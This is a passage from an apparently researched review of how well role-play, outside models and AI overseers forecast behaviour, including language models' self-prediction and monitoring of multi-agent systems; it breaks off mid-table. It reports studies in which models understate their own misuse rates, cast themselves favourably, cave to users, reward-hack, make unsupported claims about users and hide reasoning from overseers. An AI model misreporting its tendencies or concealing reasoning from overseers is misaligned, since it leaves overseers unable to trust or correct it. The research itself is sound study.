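The 105 simulations cover only eight conflicts, and 22 of them concern the same strike. Simulated interaction was more accurate than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally accurate, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the eight conflicts may not be typical of others. Green chose conflicts with readily available information and acknowledges that game theory might work better on other types. The advantage of simulated interaction didn't depend much on difficulty. Its error rate was 49 per cent lower than the game theorists' in the four conflicts they found easiest and 45 per cent lower in the four they found hardest.

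Multiple-choice answers make the task easier than forecasting a live conflict. In six of the eight cases, whoever wrote the options already knew what had happened. A forecaster in the middle of a dispute has to think of the possible outcomes first, and may leave out the one that occurs. Even afterwards, the correct answer wasn't always clear. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10, and in three conflicts most of them thought no option fully matched the real decision. On these ratings, simulated interaction averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choices 4.1, so the main result doesn't depend on counting only exact matches.

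The experiments also tested game theorists more than game theory. Of the 558 experts Green first contacted, only 21 supplied forecasts. They worked unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and there is no evidence that they built formal models. Economics students who read the experts' explanations rated their use of game theory 2.2 out of 10 on average. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about the debate, describes a further objection from the economist Gary Bolton that designing a good role-play already requires some knowledge of game theory.

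Advocates of simulated interaction have produced nearly all of this evidence. Armstrong had studied role-playing for years and supplied the role-play results for four of the six cases in Green's first study. Armstrong also told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong then wrote a favourable assessment of the paper. Armstrong disclosed all this and invited a replication by someone who expected game theory to do better. Three years later, Green could find no comparable research except Armstrong's and Green's own.

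None of these studies collected forecasts from the real parties before they decided. The results therefore favour one kind of observer over another, but they don't show whether role-players predict better than the real parties.

### Casting language models in the roles

Language models could make simulated interaction much cheaper, since a developer can run hundreds of simulations without recruiting anyone. But no published study appears to have used language models to repeat Green's comparison and scored the forecasts against what the real parties decided.

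Past conflicts are a poor test for models because the training data may include their outcomes. Green could ask students whether they recognised a disguised conflict and exclude those who did, but a model may use what it learned about the outcome without reporting it. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) addresses this problem by using a conflict that began after the models' training ended.

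*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) has the closest existing design. Groups of students represented countries or organisations in four scenarios, including the US–China trade war and tensions over Greenland. Each group chose one economic, one security and one political action, and language models played the same scenarios. Some of these disputes were still developing, so researchers could compare both sets of choices with what governments did next.

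*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had language models act as eight nations over 14 days of simulated events and scored how far they escalated. The scores measure how models behave when they play governments. They would forecast a real crisis only if governments behaved the same way.

### The same model as participant and onlooker

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested the same eight models as participants and as observers. They used discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark replies that change their minds. They collected 3,016 pairs, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post, and showed the models every reply separately. In the first-person condition, the model played the original poster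 and said whether the reply had changed its view. In the third-person condition, it predicted, as an outside observer, whether the poster's view had changed.

Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the first-person condition, the models were wrong between 41 and 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. These error rates follow from κ, which ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half the replies had succeeded, chance agreement is 50 per cent however often a model answers yes, so κ equals 1 minus twice the error rate.

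All eight models became more resistant to persuasion as onlookers. They missed more of the successful replies and wrongly accepted fewer of the unsuccessful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all that model's judgements.

| Role | Missed successes | False alarms | Total error | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original poster | 8.0% | 37.6% | 45.6% | 0.09 |
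| Onlooker | 38.2% | 8.6% | 46.8% | 0.06 |

This model accepted about 80 per cent of the replies when acting as the poster and 20 per cent when acting as an onlooker, yet its total error hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that models tend to agree with whoever is addressing them. This tendency would affect a model's answers more in the first-person condition, where the challenge is addressed to it, than when it judges as an onlooker.

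Outside the experiment, the better role would depend on how often replies succeed. Suppose only 10 per cent of replies change the poster's mind and Gemini reacts to each kind of reply as it did in the experiment. It would be wrong 69 per cent of the time as the poster and 23 per cent as an onlooker. Its caution as an onlooker would reduce its errors but not make it a useful forecaster, because always answering no would be wrong only 10 per cent of the time.

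The models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people, so combining their answers would leave many of their shared mistakes in place. They weighed most features of the text better as onlookers than as posters. For instance, as posters they were much more reluctant than people to change their minds when the original post was long, and this difference shrank when they became onlookers.

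The first-person condition resembles role thinking more than simulated interaction, because the model judges one reply and nobody responds to its answer. The weak results therefore fit Green and Armstrong's finding that imagining a role adds little, but they don't show what would happen if several models argued with each other.

### When a model's forecast and its acting disagree

Asking a model what a character would do and letting it play the character can give different results. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the trust game. The first player receives $10 and can send any part of it to the second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return.

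Three models played as the first player while role-playing people of various ages, jobs and personalities. The second player followed a fixed rule and returned $1, $3 or $5 each round, or everything available if that was less. Before playing, the models forecast how much they would send in each of six rounds. Their forecasts differed from what they actually sent, and the gap usually grew in later rounds.

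The researchers also asked the models how traits such as age affect trust, then showed them their answers before they played. This made two Llama models act more consistently with those answers, but removed what consistency Gemma 2 27B had shown. All three models are old, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length may be more consistent.

This experiment compared models with themselves, so it can't show whether their forecasts or their acting came closer to human behaviour. But it means developers can't assume that asking a model a quick question will give the same answer as running a full simulation.

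### Where simulated people differ from real ones

If the party being predicted is a language model, a forecaster can sample it on similar scenarios. A simulation of people depends on the model behaving like them, which it often stops doing over several rounds. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models play a ten-round game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round and could put some into a common fund. Every token in the fund returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group as a whole gained 0.6.

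People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less as the game goes on. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, at every model size. The models cooperated less when the game had a known, fixed end, but they didn't cut their contributions even when told it was the last round. Teo cites a 2026 comparison of 25 other models in which cooperation did collapse in the last round of a fixed-length game. A correction that makes one model behave more like people could therefore have the opposite effect on another.

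Capable models can also reason too far ahead. In a guessing game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should choose 33, and one who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22. People's first guesses cluster near 37, but in another study that Teo cites, leading models guessed around 18. If such models acted out a negotiation, they might expect more careful reasoning from the other side than a real negotiator would.

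Simulations can also reproduce the usual result without reproducing how much people vary. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave a range of older models the instructions from nine experiments on decisions such as how much stock to order. The models often reproduced the effect found in people, but their answers frequently had a different spread. *Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated supporters of a political party differed from one another less than real supporters do.

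The spread of simulated outcomes matters when a forecaster uses the share of simulations with a given outcome as the probability of that outcome. Suppose that 60 per cent of a certain kind of dispute end in a settlement, but 95 per cent of the simulations do. The simulations correctly favour settlement, yet the expected Brier loss is 0.24 + (0.95 − 0.60)², or about 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 from a 50/50 forecast. Running more simulations wouldn't correct this. The forecaster would have to compare earlier simulations with real outcomes and adjust the probabilities.

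A simulation must also work out what happens once everyone has moved. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests this step in Diplomacy by giving models every player's orders and asking for the resulting position. GPT-6-Sol got the whole position right 40.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.1 per cent for a simple rule that carried out every order as written. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 65.1 per cent after training on the task. GPT-6-Sol usually had most of the details right, but in a long simulation a small error can change every later move. Ordinary software could handle this step in Diplomacy because the rules are fixed, but not in a trade war, because nobody can write complete rules for one.

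Simulated players can still be useful when researchers fit or check them against human choices, as Manning and Horton did with their instructed agents. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) also reports promising results from using data generated by language models to model people's decisions in persuasion games.

When the real parties have already talked, a capable model can read what they said. Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann gave GPT-5 and paid human forecasters the same transcripts of conversations held before three laboratory games. GPT-5 consistently predicted the players' moves better than the human forecasters did, especially when the players' interests were aligned and both could send messages. A simulation would have had to invent those conversations. Simulation is likely to be most useful before talks begin, when there is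 no transcript to read.

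## Whether language models predict themselves better than outside models do

When one of the parties is a language model, a forecaster can ask the model what it would do instead of simulating it. The answer is more useful than an outsider's forecast only if the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside model with the same record lacks. A human negotiator has such information, for example a private limit on what they will pay. A language model's habits come from its training, and it may not be able to report them.

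### The standard test

Most later studies adapt a test from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). Researchers record how a target model answers many prompts, then train both the target and an outside model on the same questions and answers about that behaviour. Both models then predict how the target will answer new prompts. If the target predicts better, it may be drawing on something that those questions and answers don't contain.

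Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a property of the target model's answer rather than the answer itself. For example, if the target would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct prediction for the second character is "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They trained on about 30,000 examples and were tested on kinds of task that the training had left out.

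| Target | Target predicts itself | Outside model predicts target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

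In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. If the model had only memorised a description of its old behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

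Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed when the answers were long, since a model can work out one word in a single step but probably not a whole story. When asked how long a response would be, or what they would call the main character of a story, their predictions were no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

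*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) cites the study as claiming evidence of privileged access, while *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites it as finding none. Both descriptions are accurate, because the second refers only to tests of whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway the target. When predicting whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent. The training also did not clearly improve models' coordination with copies of themselves, the closest the study came to a strategic interaction.

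Even the positive result has a possible explanation other than introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or in the patterns they learn most easily. GPT-4o and Llama might then be bad at imitating each other even if neither can introspect. Testing the pair in both directions doesn't rule this out.

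The test also compares different models rather than different roles. An observer that is a copy of the target has the same weights (the numbers learned in training), so it would share any advantage stored in them. The participant would then differ only in having its own instructions, private messages and reasoning, and a developer could share those with the observer too.

### How well models describe their own tendencies

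Developers usually care more about a model's tendencies, such as how often it gives in to pressure, than about the second character of an answer. Blandfort and Pawar tested forecasts of tendencies with nine evaluations covering demographic bias, sycophancy, capability, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), misuse, lying under pressure and the conduct of AI agents. The twelve model entries were six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), with each frontier model entered twice, once with reasoning and once without.

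Every evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The forecaster predicts this rate for each subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which shows how well the forecaster identifies the subjects where the model gives in most. A forecaster that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0.

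| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, given its measured record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst, given that record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same questions about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
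| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The model's behaviour in similar, invented scenarios | 0.14 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

If a forecast has a correlation of r with the outcome, adjusting it with the best-fitting straight line makes its squared error lower by a fraction r² than that of always forecasting the average rate. As a rough guide, the model's forecast from its own record would reduce the error by about 4 per cent, the analyst's forecast by 8 per cent, and a forecast based on the average behaviour of other models by 28 per cent. The model's forecast from a bare description would reduce it by almost nothing.

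The analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, knew which model it was profiling. It predicted the models better than they predicted themselves, by 0.10 (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.19). Claude may have done better because it reads records better than the smaller models do. But the smaller models predicted another model from its record about as well as they predicted themselves from their own. If they had privileged access to themselves, they should have found their own record easier to use.

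Two more controls support the same conclusion. Asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. Each model's answers also had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of the other models in the study, so they described AI assistants in general almost as well as the model giving them. The 0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence, because averaging several forecasts usually improves them, whoever they are about.

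Forecasting a model's behaviour by sampling it in similar invented scenarios can be unreliable. Results ranged from −0.15 for reward hacking to 0.56 for agentic misalignment, which includes scenarios about blackmail and leaks. Scenarios that people consider similar may not bring out the same behaviour in the model.

The figure of 0.53 isn't a forecast in the ordinary sense, because it uses what other models did in the very conditions being tested. A developer facing a new situation wouldn't have it. Blandfort and Pawar use it mainly to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model:

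1 − (r/c)².

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation possible given measurement noise. The share is about 0.04 for capability, because the models do badly on the same subjects, so each model has little distinctive behaviour to predict. It reaches about 0.97 in evaluations of whether agents violate a policy.

Privileged access should help most in those two policy evaluations, but their results are inconsistent. In one, a model forecasting from its own record scored 0.15 and the analyst scored −0.12. In the other, the model scored 0.01 and the analyst 0.22. Across all the evaluations, a model that saw the exact questions added a little to what could be predicted from the other models' behaviour, with a partial correlation of 0.12. This could reflect self-knowledge or careful reading of the questions.

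### A bias in the model's favour

Models consistently made more favorable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. In evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. In capability evaluations, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves. The pattern resembles wishful thinking in people, though the experiment doesn't show that the models want anything. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is less secure than their planned comparisons.

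On PropensityBench, which measures misuse under pressure, models nearly always said they would not misuse anything, and they understated their actual rates by 42 points on average. Their answers had no correlation with where the misuse happened, so they are harder to correct than a steady 15-point understatement, which could be fixed by adding 15 points to every forecast. When the models were asked about AI agents in general, their answers had a correlation of 0.26 with where the misuse happened, so they had relevant knowledge that they didn't apply to themselves.

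The frontier models' descriptions of themselves were only 0.02 better than the smaller models' (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement with scale is still possible. The frontier models made better use of the exact questions when they could reason first, but their forecasts of AI agents in general improved just as much.

Training a model on its own record creates a further problem because it also changes the model's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way. The models learned to predict the tendencies in their training data, but their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training, and they didn't get better at predicting other kinds of behaviour. To limit the change in behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept a model's ordinary behaviour almost the same during training, but this didn't improve the model's predictions about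 itself.

### When a model's explanation helps an outsider

A model might have useful information about itself but be bad at turning it into a rate. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore had an outside model make the predictions. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The outside model then predicts the first model's answer for a second patient, who differs in at most two features, such as age or cholesterol. It predicts once with the explanation and once without.

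The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations from all 18 models helped, by 11 to 37 per cent on this scale. To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Family of the model being predicted | Its own explanation | Another family's explanation |
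|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was more useful in every family, but the advantage was small, at 1.7 to 4.3 points, with no interval including zero. If the outside model were right 70 per cent of the time without an explanation, then on the GPT-5 figures the target's own explanation would raise this to 80.8 per cent and another family's explanation would raise it to 79.5 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

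Some of the advantage may also come from the target's access to its private reasoning when explaining itself. Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, had the smallest advantage. Private reasoning gives a participant an advantage, but only if the observer can't read it.

Explanations can also mislead. About 6 to 15 per cent of them led every outside model to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

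### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, where the possible causes are much more varied. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that produces random numbers. An investigating model tested whether the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the mistake by changing them to "a" and "b". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the new ones.

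The researchers turned the results of thousands of such experiments into claims of the form "this edit will change this behaviour". They labelled a claim true if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it moved it by 15 or less. They then ran the standard test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training one copy of each model on 23,944 claims about itself and a separate copy on the same number about the other model.

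Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Training helped all four small models predict as well as, or nearly as well as, Claude Opus 4.8, a capable outsider that read the same transcripts without any training on the target.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of questions. Training improved self-prediction in three families of open models, but the researchers didn't find that models consistently predicted themselves better than outside models did. Frontier models could also fail to predict themselves in easy cases. Adding a short misleading statement to one arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials. When shown both versions, GPT-5.5 predicted that its answer would stay the same.

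Always predicting "no change" can look accurate when edits rarely have an effect, so Zeng and colleagues score each model by how much better it predicts than a simple rule based only on that model's overall tendencies.

### Why the results differ

The tests require models to predict different things. A model can produce the next word in a single pass through its network, so training may teach it to report something it has already computed. But no single pass contains the rate at which the model gives in to users across a whole subject. Blandfort and Pawar offer this explanation themselves, and it fits the failures with long answers in *Looking Inward*.

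Explaining a single answer is closer to predicting the next word than to predicting a general tendency. Mayne and colleagues' questions also listed only a few features, so a model could name the two or three that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of odd behaviour in long conversations. Explanations from models that hadn't been trained to give them didn't help outside forecasters. Explanations from models that had been trained helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

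The studies also differ in how small an advantage they could detect. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions for every model, enough to detect a difference in accuracy of a point or so. Karvonen and colleagues tested each trained model on about 1,400 or 1,500 claims. At an accuracy near 75 per cent, the standard error on that many claims is about 1.1 points, so they could easily have missed an advantage of a point or so, though they would almost certainly have detected one as large as the 17 points by which Llama beat GPT-4o.

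The amount of training data is a less convincing explanation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that with varied tasks, models must first learn the target's general habits, and that privileged access might appear only after more training. But in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), self-knowledge helped most when data was scarce. With 0.8 per cent of the training examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores at describing its own internal features. Qwen3-8B, learning to describe Llama's features, reached 24 to 66 per cent of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. The same two models showed no privileged access in Karvonen and colleagues' test, which suggests that the task matters more than the model.

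On this evidence, models probably have some privileged access to what they are about to output and to their reasons for a simple decision. A record of past behaviour is a better guide to their tendencies across many situations, and an outside model can use that record at least as well as the model being predicted.

### Hidden facts in games

None of these tests of self-prediction involves a strategic interaction. Some of the agent evaluations include a simulated user, but nobody chooses moves to counter the model's. Two studies from 2026 test what models know about their opponents as they play games, but neither gives an outside model the same record for comparison, so they can't show whether participants or observers predict better.

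In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B about hidden facts in a game to get each model's stated beliefs. They also estimated the same facts from the model's activations with a probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations. They fitted the weights on games where they knew the answer and tested the probe on new ones.

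| Game | Opponents | Hidden fact | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with two moves | Fixed odds | The opponent's odds | Probe |
| Zero-sum game with two moves | No play yet | The equilibrium | Probe |
| Simplified poker | Language models | An opponent's card | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Language models | Which player is the chameleon | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Language models | The secret word | Stated belief |

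In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word. This game and the poker game are full strategic interactions, because all sides try to read and mislead one another. In the repeated game, by contrast, the payoffs depend on both players but the opponent never adapts.

The probe had an advantage over the model because it learned from many games with known answers. Sobotka and colleagues therefore fitted a similar formula directly to the facts in the prompt. This formula estimated the opponent's odds almost as well as the probe did, but it stayed near chance for the equilibrium, which takes more calculation. So the activations contain conclusions that the models failed to state, but counting past moves works about as well for predicting the next move of an opponent with fixed odds. The one failure,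 with the secret word, may be due to the method, because the researchers had to use a cruder readout without fitted weights in that case.

The probes also became less reliable as the games went on. After each move, Sobotka and colleagues compared the change in the decoded belief with the change that Bayes's rule requires. Agreement between the two fell to less than half its initial level by the tenth round of the repeated game, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon.

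### Beliefs that don't determine the move

Knowing what a model believes about its opponent is still not enough to predict what the model will do. In the repeated game, the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama closed only 34 per cent of the gap between random play and the best possible play, and best replies to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96 per cent of the rest. The models also did not fully use the beliefs they stated.

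Part of the reason was the models' preference for the letter A. When A was the best reply, the models often chose it with a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, they chose it much less reliably. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this preference and changed the models' moves, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. A forecaster with a record of earlier games could notice the preference without knowing anything about the models' beliefs.

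Newer models may have less trouble acting on their predictions. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini mostly played the best reply to its stated belief when it had two moves to choose from, but did so less often when it had three.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) follows a model's beliefs and moves through its written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds against scripted opponents. Some scripts ignored the model's moves, while tit-for-tat and a "grim" script, which defects forever after one defection, responded to them. After every sentence of reasoning, the researchers made the model name the script it was facing and the move it would choose. The table gives the average probability of the best move.

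| Opponent | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Moves at random | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The model's immediate answer was therefore a poor forecast of its own move. Its belief about the opponent usually settled first, but its choice of move typically didn't settle until 98 per cent of the way through the reasoning. An observer reading along couldn't have been sure of the move much earlier either.

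The activations sometimes gave earlier hints. In one round, they pointed towards words such as "exploit" 605 tokens before the model wrote one. In 71 per cent of rounds, they pointed towards words about punishment although the written reasoning contained none. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers counted any word that was among the top 20 candidates at any point in a long text.

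Tit-for-tat was the only opponent against which reasoning made the model play worse. In 95 per cent of the rounds where the model misidentified its opponent, it had named the right one earlier and then switched. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable because the model saw only the last ten rounds, and if both sides had defected in all ten, tit-for-tat looked exactly like an opponent that always defects.

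Cooperating once would have shown the model whether its opponent was playing tit-for-tat or always defecting. A player scored 3 points a round for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating against a defector, and according to the prompt, the game had a 70 per cent chance of continuing after each round. After a run of mutual defection, a model that keeps defecting can expect 1/0.3, or about 3.3 points. A model that cooperates can expect 7 points if the opponent plays tit-for-tat, and 2.3 if the opponent always defects and the model goes back to defecting. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected score if the chance of tit-for-tat exceeds about 21 per cent. But against tit-for-tat, the model's average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. Das and Dube also found that the model expressed less confusion as the game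 went on, whether or not its belief was right.

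## What to expect of an AI overseer watching many agents

An AI overseer may be able to read the logs of every agent it watches, while each agent usually knows only its own instructions and what the others have told it. A small example shows how much the extra logs could help.

Two agents negotiate for different clients, and they reach a deal only if both concede. Each client gives its agent a private instruction, which is equally likely to be flexible or firm. A flexible agent concedes 90 per cent of the time and a firm one concedes 10 per cent of the time. The clients choose independently, and every forecaster knows these odds.

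An overseer without logs has to give each agent a 50 per cent chance of conceding. The chance of a deal is then 25 per cent, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. An agent knows its own instruction but not the other one. If it is flexible, it puts the chance of a deal at 45 per cent and expects a loss of 0.2475. If it is firm, it puts the chance at 5 per cent and expects a loss of 0.0475. Its average loss is 0.1475. An overseer who reads both instructions can separate four equally likely cases:

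| First agent | Second agent | Chance of a deal | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | 81% | 0.1539 |
| Flexible | Firm | 9% | 0.0819 |
| Firm | Flexible | 9% | 0.0819 |
| Firm | Firm | 1% | 0.0099 |

These average 0.0819. Knowing one instruction therefore gives an agent a little over a third of the improvement the overseer gets from knowing both.

An agent has a larger advantage in forecasting its own move. Its expected loss is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an overseer without logs. But if the agent's stated probability is 0.4 away from the correct one, the error adds 0.4², or 0.16, to its loss and cancels the advantage. In this example, the agent would report 50 per cent whatever its instruction. A bias that always points the same way can do less damage. An agent that exaggerates its willingness to concede might report 50 per cent when firm and 100 per cent when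 flexible. Its average loss would be 0.175, and an overseer who knew the pattern could convert the reports back to 10 and 90 per cent.

As the number of agents grows, each agent's private knowledge explains less of the outcome. Suppose ten agents have such instructions and the task is to predict how many will concede. The expected squared error is 2.5 for an overseer without logs, 2.34 for an agent that knows only its own instruction, and 0.9 for an overseer with all ten logs.

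### What the example assumes

These figures depend on assumptions that may not hold for real agents. The table shows how changing some of these assumptions affects the expected loss on the two-agent deal.

| Version of the example | Overseer without logs | One agent | Overseer with both logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1875 | 0.1475 | 0.0819 |
| Each agent has already chosen its move | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.0819 |
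| Both agents always have the same instruction | 0.2419 | 0.0819 | 0.0819 |
| Each instruction has a 20% chance of switching after the overseer reads it | 0.1875 | 0.1475 | 0.155 |

If a developer gives two copies of a model the same prompt, each copy can infer the other's instruction from its own, so the second copy's log gives the overseer no additional information.

Out-of-date logs can reverse the result, with the agent predicting better than the overseer once the chance of an unseen switch exceeds about 17 per cent. When the chance is 20 per cent, an overseer who doesn't allow for switches, and keeps forecasting 81, 9 or 1 per cent, has a loss of 0.179, which is hardly better than having no logs.

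Something similar happens in practice when a log shows a message that the agent hasn't yet read. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), groups of agents, each working for a different user, filled a shared food order or travel booking. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99 per cent of episodes across four models, the request went to the agent that placed the order. But when the order went through, the request was in that agent's context, the text a model works from, in only 47 to 67 per cent of episodes.

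The final order complied with the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when the request was in context and 19 to 36 per cent of the time when it wasn't. At the midpoints of these ranges, a forecaster who knew whether the request was in context would have a Brier loss of about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for one who knew only that somebody had sent it.

Messages can also be false. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents made at least one claim about a person that their information didn't support in 58 per cent of team episodes with Claude Opus 5 and 53 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. A Claude model identified these claims, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones. Still, an overseer can't assume that everything a transcript says about users is true.

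*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons why a supervising agent may know less than the agents under it. An agent's context contains text that the supervisor hasn't seen, a model's behaviour is hard to work out from its weights, and an agent may reveal only part of its reasoning. The paper argues for these obstacles rather than testing them, and they are not equally serious for a forecaster. A developer can give the overseer the missing text. Weights are hard for the agents to interpret too, and the tests of self-prediction suggest that models know little more about their own tendencies than outsiders do. Hidden reasoning is the clearest way an agent could have useful information that the overseer lacks.

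Reading everything may also be impractical. A team of Claude Opus 5 agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens to run 74 scenarios once each, or about 46 million per scenario, according to Paliskara and colleagues. Much of this was probably the same text read repeatedly, but an overseer of many agents will often have to work from extracts or summaries, which can leave out the instruction that matters.

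### Behaviour that appears only in groups

The overseer in the example also knows exactly how often flexible and firm agents concede. A developer would have to estimate those rates, perhaps by testing one agent at a time. If the rates change when agents work together, the overseer will make the same mistake about all of them, and its errors will add up across the group.

In the version with n agents, reading every log reduces the expected squared error by 0.16n. Suppose the overseer's probabilities are too high by an average of δ (delta). The predicted number of concessions is then too high by nδ, which adds n²δ² to the squared error. The two amounts are equal when

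δ = 0.4 / √n.

An average error of 40 percentage points cancels the benefit of the logs when the overseer watches one agent. An average error of 13 points is enough to cancel it for ten agents, and 4 points is enough for a hundred.

Much larger errors than this occur. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both. Catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients, at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, so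 the average was at least $1,445. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

In the other task, they had to write a program that recommends news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety, measured by the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

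| Claude model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
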